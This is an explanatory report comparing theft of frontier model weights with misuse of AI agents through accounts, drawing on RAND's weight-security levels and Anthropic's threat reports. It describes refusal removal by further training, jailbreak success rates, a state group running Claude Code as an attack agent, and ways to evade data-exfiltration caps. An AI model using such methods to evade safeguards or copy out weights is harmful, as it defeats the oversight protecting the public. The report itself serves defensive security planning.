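# Dividing AI security effort between protecting model weights and preventing misuse of agents through accounts

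## The two routes to a frontier model's abilities

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build most of them and keep their best models closed, so customers use a model over the internet and never receive a copy. Someone who wants a closed model's abilities for a harmful purpose can either steal the file that holds the model or use the service through an account, like any other customer. Guarding the file is fairly ordinary information security, though against unusually strong opponents. Stopping misuse through accounts is closer to how a bank prevents fraud. A company needs to do both and has to decide how to divide its security effort between them.

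### What the file holds and what the customer buys

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of small, connected processing units. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, the developer runs enormous numbers of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, ending up with a file that contains the final weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

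*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, explains why that file is the most valuable thing to steal. The weights are the product of everything expensive that went into the model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. Anyone who wants to reproduce them has to pay for all of that again, but someone with a copy needs only the architecture (the layout of the network) and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the file anyway. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, while the reported cost of training GPT-4 was $78 million. A thief would pay more today than the 2024 figure suggests, because newer models work through much longer chains of reasoning before they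 answer, but the bill would still be tiny next to the cost of training.

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so they are hard to send out of a company's network unnoticed but easy to carry out in a bag on storage drives.

Customers use the model without handling its weights. The provider loads the weights onto its own servers, runs the model on each request, and sends back the response. People usually log in through a website or an app. Software connects through an application programming interface (API) and includes an API key with each request. The key is a secret string that the provider uses to identify whom to charge, and it works for anyone who has it.

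On its own, a model only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model connected to tools that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. To build one, a developer adds scaffolding, which is software that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, runs each command the model produces, and feeds the result back in so that the model can produce the next. The provider may supply the scaffolding, but customers and attackers can also build their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the group ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a machine set up for security testing and connected it to openly available hacking tools, so that the model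 carried out attacks instead of suggesting them. The group used no more techniques than dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk. It differed from them in the scaffolding it had built around the model, which it accessed as a customer.

### Where the line between the routes falls

The theft route means stealing a copy of the weights by breaking into the network, getting help from an insider or physically reaching the hardware. RAND counted 38 methods that could contribute to such a theft, from unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in. The account route means using the service through its normal interface to cause harm. The attacker may use a genuine account, one opened under a false identity or one taken from its owner.

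A stolen API key gives the thief access to the model but not a copy of its weights, though the two kinds of theft are sometimes confused. Every request still goes to the provider's servers, and the provider can read the requests, block them or cancel the key. The same holds for an account in a false name. The provider may be wrong about who the user is but still sees their requests, although it may not pick out the harmful ones from an enormous volume of ordinary ones. If someone runs a stolen copy of the model, the provider sees none of the requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that whoever obtains the weights could strip out the protections and pass an unrestricted version around.

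Distillation falls between the two routes. An attacker uses accounts to collect a model's outputs and trains another model on them, gaining their own system without stealing any files. RAND includes distillation among the 38 methods but leaves other misuse through legitimate APIs out of scope. Its security levels, from SL1 to SL5, grade the protection of weights and very little else, so a laboratory could reach SL5 even if criminals used its agents every day through paid accounts.

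People can also get a capable model without either route by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Chinese developers have embraced this kind of release, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think it is closing the gap in AI capability between China and the United States. RAND holds that once a developer has made a model public, guarding particular copies of it has no value. Open-weight models also reduce the value of guarding closed models, though less drastically, because an attacker has less reason to steal or sneak into a closed model when a free download is nearly as good.

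### Who the attackers are

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", based on what they can bring to a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in a later RAND study of how to protect research ideas.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
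| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

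Insiders don't fit the table well. A disgruntled researcher has far less than a million dollars or ten colleagues, but already has access to the building and its computer systems. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because robust defence against them costs about as much as defence against a crime syndicate, even though the measures overlap only in part. The experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 study disagreed about many things, but they broadly agreed that the insider risk was significant and deserved a lot of effort. This risk applies mostly to the theft route, since an outsider can open an account without an insider's help.

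Rival companies might want the weights too, but their best-documented way of getting a model's abilities is through accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of distilling American models on a large scale.

Ranking attackers by class makes sense for theft, because stealing a well-guarded file takes people, money and patience. The ranking seems a much poorer guide to the account route, where almost anyone can get in. CyberScoop reports that the misuse Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026)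 concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tooling between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the rest of the score. However, the company used its own scale to score attackers it had caught, and included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The sample omits skilled attackers who avoided notice, and including them might have shown a stronger link. Still, the finding makes it hard to assume that an attacker with a small budget poses a small threat once they have a capable agent.

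### What a provider runs against misuse

Safeguards are all the measures a provider uses to prevent harmful use of its service. Several can apply to a single request. The provider may have checked the customer's identity before opening the account. A classifier, which is a program that scores requests or outputs for signs of prohibited use, can block or flag the request before the model responds. The model itself may refuse because its developer trained it to. A classifier may then score the response, and monitoring software can later check the logs for patterns of misuse that may not be visible in any single request.

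Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says human investigators then review suspicious activity, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Guru and colleagues describe two more recent measures. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some activity outright at the request level, such as ransomware development. Work that both attackers and defenders do goes through a verification programme so that legitimate security staff can continue it.

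Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the refusals too, and can try to train them out, but avoids the company's classifiers, logs, investigators and account bans. Preventing theft of the weights is therefore a separate job, and laboratories treat it as one. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described deployment safeguards against misuse separately from security for the weights. Outside assessors make a similar distinction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' containment measures separately from their deployment measures.

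### What there is to divide

Weight security and account safeguards draw on a laboratory's limited staff, money and engineering time in different ways. Strong weight security relies heavily on measures that take years to put in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an organisation that might ever need physical infrastructure, personnel security programmes and supply chain checks should start planning them now. Account safeguards require more ongoing work, because classifiers have to score traffic that grows with the business, staff have to review alerts, and attackers change their methods whenever they learn something from a ban.

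The two routes also meet at the servers that run the model. RAND points out that customers expect the service to be always online, which limits how far a laboratory can isolate the machines holding the weights. The team protecting the weights and the team preventing account misuse will both want the same engineers to make changes to these servers.

Security controls also cause friction, meaning inconvenience to people who have done nothing wrong. Weight security mostly inconveniences the laboratory's own researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for research ideas, and expect the constraints on daily work to become noticeable at the third level and to reshape the organisation at the fourth and fifth. They think protecting weights is less disruptive than protecting ideas. Account safeguards mostly inconvenience customers, such as a penetration tester whose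 request a classifier blocks or a small firm that has to prove who it is. A laboratory that badly needs revenue but can tolerate slower research should therefore probably divide its effort differently from one in the opposite position, even if both face the same attackers.

Incident counts are a poor basis for dividing effort between the two routes. Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts from a single year, which were only a subset of those it had banned, while RAND in 2024 knew of one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day had leaked irreversibly. Going by these counts alone, nearly all the effort would go to the account route. But account misuse leaves records on the provider's own servers, while RAND warns that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years and that victims never make many of them public. The counts also give a banned fraudster the same weight as a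 lost frontier model.

Experts disagree about whether laboratories have the balance right. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which two unnamed people placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, enough to keep out criminals but not states. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the laboratories' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about the risks. Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems.

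Two hypothetical attackers illustrate the two routes. The first paid a laboratory employee to copy the model's weights and now runs the model on rented chips in another country, without the laboratory's knowledge. The second uses the model through fifty accounts, a dozen in other people's names and the rest accessed with stolen API keys the attacker bought. Every request from these accounts passes through the laboratory's classifiers. Staff closed six of the accounts last week, but the attacker had replaced them by the next morning. The laboratory has money for ten more people, who could restrict access to the weights or work out what connects the fifty accounts.

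## Comparing what a stolen copy and an account give an attacker

An attacker who steals a model's weights and one who misuses it through accounts may be using the same model, but they differ in what they can make it do, who can watch them, how long their access lasts and what they pay for it. RAND wrote that stealing the weights gives an attacker the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". That seems right about safeguards, but a thief still needs hardware, engineering and time, and these requirements largely determine who benefits from a copy.

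| Property | Stolen copy | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | Classifiers stay behind; further training can remove refusals | The attacker has to get round them again and again |
| What the provider sees | Nothing | Every request |
| Revoking access | Not possible | Bans, cancelled keys, patches, withdrawal of the model |
| Scale | Whatever the thief's own hardware can run | The provider's hardware, within account limits |
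| Further training | Unrestricted | Only where the provider sells it |
| How long the gain lasts | Shrinks as newer models appear | Keeps up with the newest model, until a ban |
| Cost to start | The theft, then roughly $100 an hour | A subscription or a stolen key |

### Removing the safeguards

A thief doesn't get the classifiers along with the weights, so the only safeguard left to remove is the model's trained refusals, which takes further training. Most of the evidence on how well that works comes from open-weight models. It applies to stolen models because a thief is in much the same technical position as someone who downloaded weights legally. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained specifically to disable their safeguards.

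OpenAI tested such training on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, while its scores held up on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They assumed an attacker with real expertise and a seven-figure computing budget. But that budget also had to cover a more ambitious attempt to improve the model at biology and hacking, and removing refusals alone is probably much cheaper.

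Even after further training with OpenAI's best methods, gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on most of the experiment's tests. So a thief who trains a stolen model further gets the model's existing knowledge and some extra skill in a narrow field, but not a next-generation model.

An attacker with a stolen copy can't easily bring out knowledge the model never had. Some developers therefore filter dangerous material out of the training data, and this could be the one safeguard that still works after a theft. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but Wallace and colleagues found that cutting the biology data in gpt-oss made no obvious difference. Nobody yet knows how well filtering would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge.

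An account holder has to get past the safeguards while they are running, which is often possible. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still do it about half the time when given ten attempts. To find an upper bound on what someone could get out of o3 through an account, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. A real attacker will usually fall short of that bound, because each workaround takes several tries, all of which leave a record, and may stop working after the next patch. If a provider offers the same weights with lighter safeguards to vetted customers, an ordinary account holder can't use that version either, whereas someone who steals the weights needs no vetting.

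Some providers let customers train a model further through the API, and researchers have used these services to remove safeguards. However, the provider still holds the resulting model and can inspect the training data and delete the model.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI had discovered a serious danger in that model, it could have stopped distributing it, but it could not have reliably stopped people from using or sharing the copies they already had.

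A developer can't recall a model once it has been stolen. RAND cites the leaks of a Meta language model, which appeared online in 2023, and a Mistral model, whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in 2024. Websites can make a leaked file harder to find by removing it, but they can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

This matters most if the laboratory later finds out that it misjudged the model. Suppose it releases a model with fairly light safeguards and learns three months later that the model is much better at breaking into power companies than it appeared in testing. It can tighten the classifiers that day for every account holder, including attackers it hasn't caught, but not for a thief running a stolen copy.

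Banning an account doesn't undo the harm already done through it. If an agent has copied a hospital's patient records, the attacker still has them. But the provider can read what the agent did, warn the hospital and make the next attack harder. It can't do any of this if the attacker is running a stolen copy of the model.

How far a stolen copy spreads depends on who took it. An intelligence service has good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would give its enemies the model and reveal the break-in. A criminal group might sell the copy, and an angry employee might put it on the internet.

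### The hardware for one copy

Laboratories rarely publish the size of their closed models, but a model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) would take up 2 TB at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter.

To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the calculations. The H200, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, has 141 GB of memory, so 2,000 GB of weights need at least 15 of them. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so the model needs two servers, which have 2,256 GB in total. That leaves 256 GB, or 16 GB per GPU, and most of it is used for the model's running memory of each session. This running memory grows with the length of the text, and agents produce a lot of text.

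Amazon's cloud price list, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, puts an eight-GPU H200 server at $47.76 to $54.92 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $6.88 per H200 per hour in late November, or about $55 for eight, which is close to the top of Amazon's range. Two servers therefore cost $96 to $110 an hour, or $69,000 to $79,000 for a 30-day month.

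A thief could store the parameters at 4 bits instead, perhaps losing some quality. The file would shrink to 1 TB and fit on one server, with 128 GB to spare, at half the price. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lists a single eight-GPU H200 server as the smallest setup for the 4-bit version of its Kimi K2 Thinking model.

Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer and larger open-weight model, provides a check on these sums. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly at 4 bits in a 1.56 TB file. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release post from the vLLM project, which makes a popular open-source program for running models, the model barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, tried it on 16 B200s. The setup handled 32 requests at once at about 9 tokens a second each, which is very slow for an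 agent that has to take hundreds of steps.

It was also expensive. At the EconoTimes price of $9.52 an hour per B200, those 16 GPUs cost $152 an hour. They processed about 5.4 million input and output tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost roughly $28. RAND's 2024 estimate works out at less than $5 per million. Better tuning would narrow the difference, but a small operator will probably always pay more per token than a large provider. The small operator pays for the same two servers whether it runs three agents or twenty, while a large provider can keep its GPUs busy with requests from many customers.

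The thief also needs people who can make the model run well. vLLM's engineers had Kimi K3 working on the day Moonshot published the weights, but only after redesigning part of their software and writing new code for the model's unusual layers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that the older H200 chips struggled to serve the model at all, partly because of its size but mainly because the tuned code for them didn't exist. A thief with a secret model gets no help from the open-source community. Stealing the laboratory's own serving software along with the weights would solve much of the problem, and the two are probably on the same machines.

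The scaffolding is less of an obstacle. Lambda's instructions for connecting Anthropic's Claude Code to a self-hosted Kimi K3 amount to changing a few settings.

### The hardware for 1,000 agents

For a large operation, the thief needs enough computing power to run many agents at once and enough memory for all their sessions. Two sets of measurements give a rough idea of how much.

The first comes from a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at a set speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average input of around 27,000 tokens per request. The model tested is DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that NVIDIA lists at 1.6 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than the assumed model has. NVIDIA reports that, at 30 tokens a second per agent, a rack of 72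 of its newer GB300s serves 57.5 agents per GPU, while H200s serve only 1.4 per GPU.

The second set of figures is for Kimi K3. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*, lists 36 simultaneous sessions on 16 GB300s and 4 on 32 H200s. These sessions are longer than those in the first set, with a typical input of 64,000 tokens, and run faster, at about 56 tokens a second on the GB300s and 40 on the H200s.

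The figures below scale each result up to 1,000 agents. They use the H200 prices above and, for the GB300, the B300 price of $10.85 to $14.04 per GPU-hour, because neither price source lists the GB300.

| Measured model and hardware | GPUs for 1,000 agents | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 rack | 18, but in practice a rack of 72 | $780 to $1,010 for the rack |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200 | 720 (90 servers) | $4,300 to $4,950 |
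| Kimi K3, GB300 | 448 (28 groups of 16) | $4,860 to $6,290 |
| Kimi K3, H200 | 8,000 (250 groups of 32) | $47,800 to $55,000 |

The highest estimate is about 70 times the lowest, so any single number would be a guess. The last row mostly reflects the lack of tuned software. Artificial Analysis warns that the H200 result for DeepSeek could also improve, because its own staff, not NVIDIA's, set up that test. For a competent thief with a 2-trillion-parameter model, $1,000 to $6,000 an hour seems a fair range, or about $0.7 million to $4.3 million a month.

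The thief also has to find available GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand rental was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, and the H200 price rose by almost 15% in one week in November. A thief who needs GPUs quickly might have to sign a long contract with a company that wants to know its customer's identity.

Server rent alone would stop many attackers from running a stolen copy, judging by RAND's budgets for a single operation. A hobbyist's $1,000 buys nine or ten hours on two H200 servers, and a lone professional's $10,000 buys about four days. With $1 million, a large criminal group could rent the two servers for a year and run perhaps a couple of dozen agents, or fewer if the sessions were long. Alternatively, it could run a thousand agents for between one and six weeks. A state-sponsored group with $10 million could run a thousand agents for between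 ten weeks and a year. The most capable states could easily afford the rent and may well have the GPUs already.

None of these budgets includes the cost of stealing the weights. Hobbyists and lone professionals can realistically use a copy only if somebody else steals it and passes it on.

### How quickly a copy loses value

A thief gains from a stolen copy only what it can do that the next best available model can't. The file doesn't degrade, but this gain shrinks whenever someone releases a better model.

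Free alternatives limit how long a stolen copy gives an attacker an advantage. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and the *International AI Safety Report* update also put the lag at less than a year. If the lag is nine months, a thief who takes the weights three months after the model's release and needs another month to get them running has five months before a free download is about as good. Taking the weights before release would give the thief more time.

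The lag could change. EconoTimes also reported that American limits on advanced computing might stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or longer. Anything that slows open-weight developers makes a stolen copy more valuable and keeps it valuable for longer.

An attacker with an account can switch to newer models as the laboratory releases them. If the laboratory releases a stronger model two months after a theft, a criminal with a $20 subscription may be using a better model than the thief.

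How much a stolen model's ageing matters depends on what the attacker uses it for. It probably matters a great deal for hacking, because defenders use newer models to find and fix flaws, and an old model will find fewer and fewer that are still open. It hardly matters for sorting through intercepted messages, since a model that does the job well this year will do it just as well in three years. A state that needs the latest model could try to stay hidden in the laboratory's network and copy each new one as it appears. A single theft that the laboratory discovers and stops is therefore much less serious than an intrusion that lasts two years.

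### Is theft always worse?

A criminal who wants to break into one company and steal its customer database might need only one agent working for three days. To use a stolen copy of the model, the criminal would first have to steal the weights, which is probably beyond their means, then find an engineer who can set the model up and pay $7,000 to $8,000 to rent the two servers for those three days. An account costs very little, works within minutes and comes with the newest model. If the provider bans it on the second day, the criminal can open another, and the database may be gone before anyone reviews the logs.

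A stolen copy would give this criminal privacy and freedom from refusals, but those benefits are far too small to justify the effort of stealing it unless the criminal wants to do work that the provider reliably blocks, such as developing ransomware. Even then, a free open-weight model is a more obvious choice than stealing one from a frontier lab.

An intelligence service has different priorities. If it works through accounts, it gives an American company a running record of its targets, tools and methods, and the company can cut it off halfway through an operation. Running a stolen copy on its own machines avoids both problems. The service can also train the copy on secret material, such as flaws it has found and not disclosed, and use it against hundreds of targets without account limits. It already employs the engineers this requires.

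State-sponsored groups such as GTG-1002 use accounts. This could mean accounts are good enough for much of what states want to do, or that nobody has yet stolen a frontier model. It could also mean very little, since a state running a stolen copy would not appear in Anthropic's reports.

Theft is worse than account misuse when the thief is a state or when the copy spreads beyond the thief. If it spreads, a stolen copy could also become more practical for ordinary criminals. A gang with two servers could sell access to an unrestricted model by the hour, and if someone posted the weights online, other gangs could do the same without stealing anything. Their customers wouldn't need a million dollars or an engineer, and the laboratory would have no accounts to ban.

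## How weights are stolen, and how well they are protected

People now grade a laboratory's weight security on a scale from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed the ways to steal a model's weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and then asked what a laboratory would need to stop them.

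RAND listed most methods because it had evidence that they had worked against real systems. It included some newer methods because most of the experts who commented thought attackers were likely to adopt them, and a few because several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

### Thirty-eight methods in nine categories

The 38 methods fall into nine categories. Most of the examples involve older targets such as banks, retailers and government agencies, and few involve AI companies.

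| Category | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Uses a software flaw to take control of a machine | The LastPass breach began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix came out |
| Compromising credentials | Gets hold of genuine passwords or keys | Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, tricked its way into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung |
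| Undermining access control | Breaks the system that decides who may log in | The SolarWinds attackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud |
| Bypassing security altogether | Finds an unguarded path or a forgotten copy | Microsoft exposed 38 TB of internal data in 2023 through an access token with overly broad permissions |
| Attacking AI software | Exploits the tools that train and run models | Flaws in Ray, a framework used at many AI companies, let attackers compromise models and reach sensitive data |
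| Reaching protected data or networks | Crosses into an isolated network, taps a cable or reads signals that leak from hardware | Researchers recovered decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment |
| Physical access | Enters the building or handles a device | Thieves posing as night janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
| Supply chain | Compromises a supplier first | Attackers reached the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor |
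| Human intelligence | Bribes, threatens or plants a person | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

A laboratory can't make up for weakness in one category by spending more on another. Fully patched software won't stop an employee who takes a bribe. Most real attacks combine several methods. An attacker might trick a contractor into giving up a password, use it to find an old copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, and then send the file out slowly enough to avoid detection.

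A recruiter can lie about who they work for and what they want, which makes employees easier to recruit. RAND mentions employees who think AI is advancing too fast. A foreign agency could pose as a campaign group with the same worry and ask one of them for help. Background checks that look for debts or foreign contacts would probably not flag that employee.

### Who can use which methods

RAND scored every attack method from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). A score reflects the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the odds against any particular laboratory, which should be harder to break into than that company but may face repeated attempts by the same state. They are more useful for working out which defences matter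 against which attackers.

Some of the methods fit within an amateur's budget of $1,000. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs $180, and criminals rent out a phishing service that bypasses multifactor login for $400 a month. A zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up a lone professional's whole budget, and the most expensive costs more than twice a major criminal group's budget for one operation.

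Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for one or both of the state classes. RAND expects that only states, and only a few of them, will be able to break the encryption that other security systems depend on. States can also collect zero-days in bulk. China, for example, requires people who find a flaw to tell the government before they tell the company responsible. Several barriers can stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty can get through one barrier after another.

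The experts mostly agreed about what the three weaker classes of attacker could do, but disagreed much more about states. The scores are therefore least reliable for states, which have the most to gain from a stolen copy and can best afford to run it.

### What each security level adds

Each of the five security levels is meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number and includes all the controls of the levels below it.

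| Level | Meant to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, encrypted storage, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside penetration tests, a response team on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by two people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
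| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Output limits built into hardware, encryption during use, a ban on personal devices near the machines, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

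The step from SL2 to SL3 is especially important because SL2 doesn't attempt to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a laboratory at that level.

To reach SL4, a laboratory would need security staff who can find zero-days themselves and have dealt with intelligence agencies before. It would have to vet its investors, put leak prevention ahead of its other goals, and stop trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. That could mean rebuilding parts of its data centres.

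Nobody could reach SL5 when RAND wrote its report, and RAND thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet, including a tamper-resistant device that could run a large model while keeping its weights locked inside. The rules would also be hard to work under. Engineers couldn't plug an outside device into the isolated system to find a fault, even during a serious outage, because an attacker might have caused the outage to get someone to plug one in.

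RAND's SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use", but production use is how customers get the model. For a company that sells access around the clock, protecting the weights during production use is therefore the hardest part of SL5, and RAND had no finished answer for it.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but they disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, SL5 would provide much less protection than intended.

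### The main controls

The simplest way to protect the weights is to have fewer copies of them. A researcher may make a temporary copy and forget about it, or a training run may leave checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. At SL3, only 20 people can copy the full weights, and each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

A commercial provider can reduce the number of copies of the weights only so far, because every group of servers that runs the model holds the weights in memory. If a model needs 16 GPUs, a provider that runs it on 10,000 GPUs has 625 working copies. Central management can keep track of these copies, but the provider still needs them to run the model.

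The second control lets people use the weights without being able to read them. RAND suggests three arrangements for SL3. In the first, staff work through a small set of reviewed functions, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer. In the second, they can run any code on the weights, but the machine limits how much data comes out. In the third, they work freely on computers with no outside connections, in a room that nobody may enter or leave with a storage device.

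Reviewing the functions is harder than checking whether any of them copies the file, because a function that returns a single weight can leak the whole model if someone calls it two trillion times. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software and tools for studying how models work internally, give their users full access to the weights. Switching to narrow interfaces would therefore deprive safety researchers and others of some of their usual tools.

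RAND would limit the second arrangement to 100 people and the third to 50. Some of its experts thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces ease this conflict, because someone who can only send text to a model is much less dangerous than someone who can open the file containing its weights.

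Requiring two people to approve changes to security-critical code prevents one employee from changing it alone. This helps against dishonest employees and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. It fails if the system has an emergency override that skips the second approval, or if the second person approves changes without checking them. RAND's experts were particularly worried about "break glass" accounts, which give a few administrators or lawyers wide access for emergencies and bypass many of the usual defences.

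Isolating the hardware starts with keeping the weights on machines that do nothing else. At higher security levels, those machines have few or no outside connections. Even then, a laboratory has to keep checking that they are isolated. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks, which are supposed to have no link to the internet, found about 300 unintended communications a year.

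Ordinary encryption protects the weights while they sit on a disk or travel through a cable, but the chip has to decrypt them before using them. An attacker who controls the server can try to copy them at that point. Confidential computing protects them during use by keeping the decrypted data inside a part of the hardware that even the server's administrator can't read. The hardware also proves which software it is running before it receives the decryption key.

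The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Even if it worked as designed, it wouldn't fully protect the weights, because a capable state that gets hold of the hardware can attack the chip itself, for example by drilling into it or disturbing its power supply. It also doesn't prevent a badly designed interface from giving out the weights.

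### How long the file takes to leave

A cap on outbound data relies on weights being far larger than most of what a model needs to send out. A 2 TB model, the size assumed in the hardware estimates, is 16 trillion bits. At 1 Gbit/s, copying it out would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 Mbit/s, it would take about 18.5 days.

That would give an alert security team time to step in, but it wouldn't stop a patient attacker who goes unnoticed. RAND suggests much lower limits for machines on which researchers can run their own code. It proposes that the data leaving in a year should total less than 1 percent of the size of the weights, and gives the example of a server limited to 400 KB an hour.

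A thief can reduce the amount of data they need to copy out. Ordinary file compression probably helps little, because weights look almost random. A 4-bit copy is half the size of an 8-bit one, and RAND warns that it could still perform well. Many large models are also divided into "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. RAND thinks that part of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

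| What the thief takes | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 570 years |
| 4-bit copy, 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 285 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy, 250 GB | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 71 years |

RAND therefore recommends setting the cap as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. For a 2 TB model, that means assuming a thief needs to copy out only 200 GB. Making that take a year, by which time a free model may be about as good, requires a cap of roughly 50 kbit/s.

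A thief can also weaken the protection by splitting the file across several connections. If a laboratory caps each connection at 10 Mbit/s but the thief controls ten of them, the full file leaves in less than two days. The cap therefore has to apply to the total traffic leaving the protected machines. The thief can also send the file slowly. At 1 Mbit/s, which hardly shows up in a large company's traffic, the 4-bit copy takes about three months, and an alarm that looks only for sudden bursts of data could miss it.

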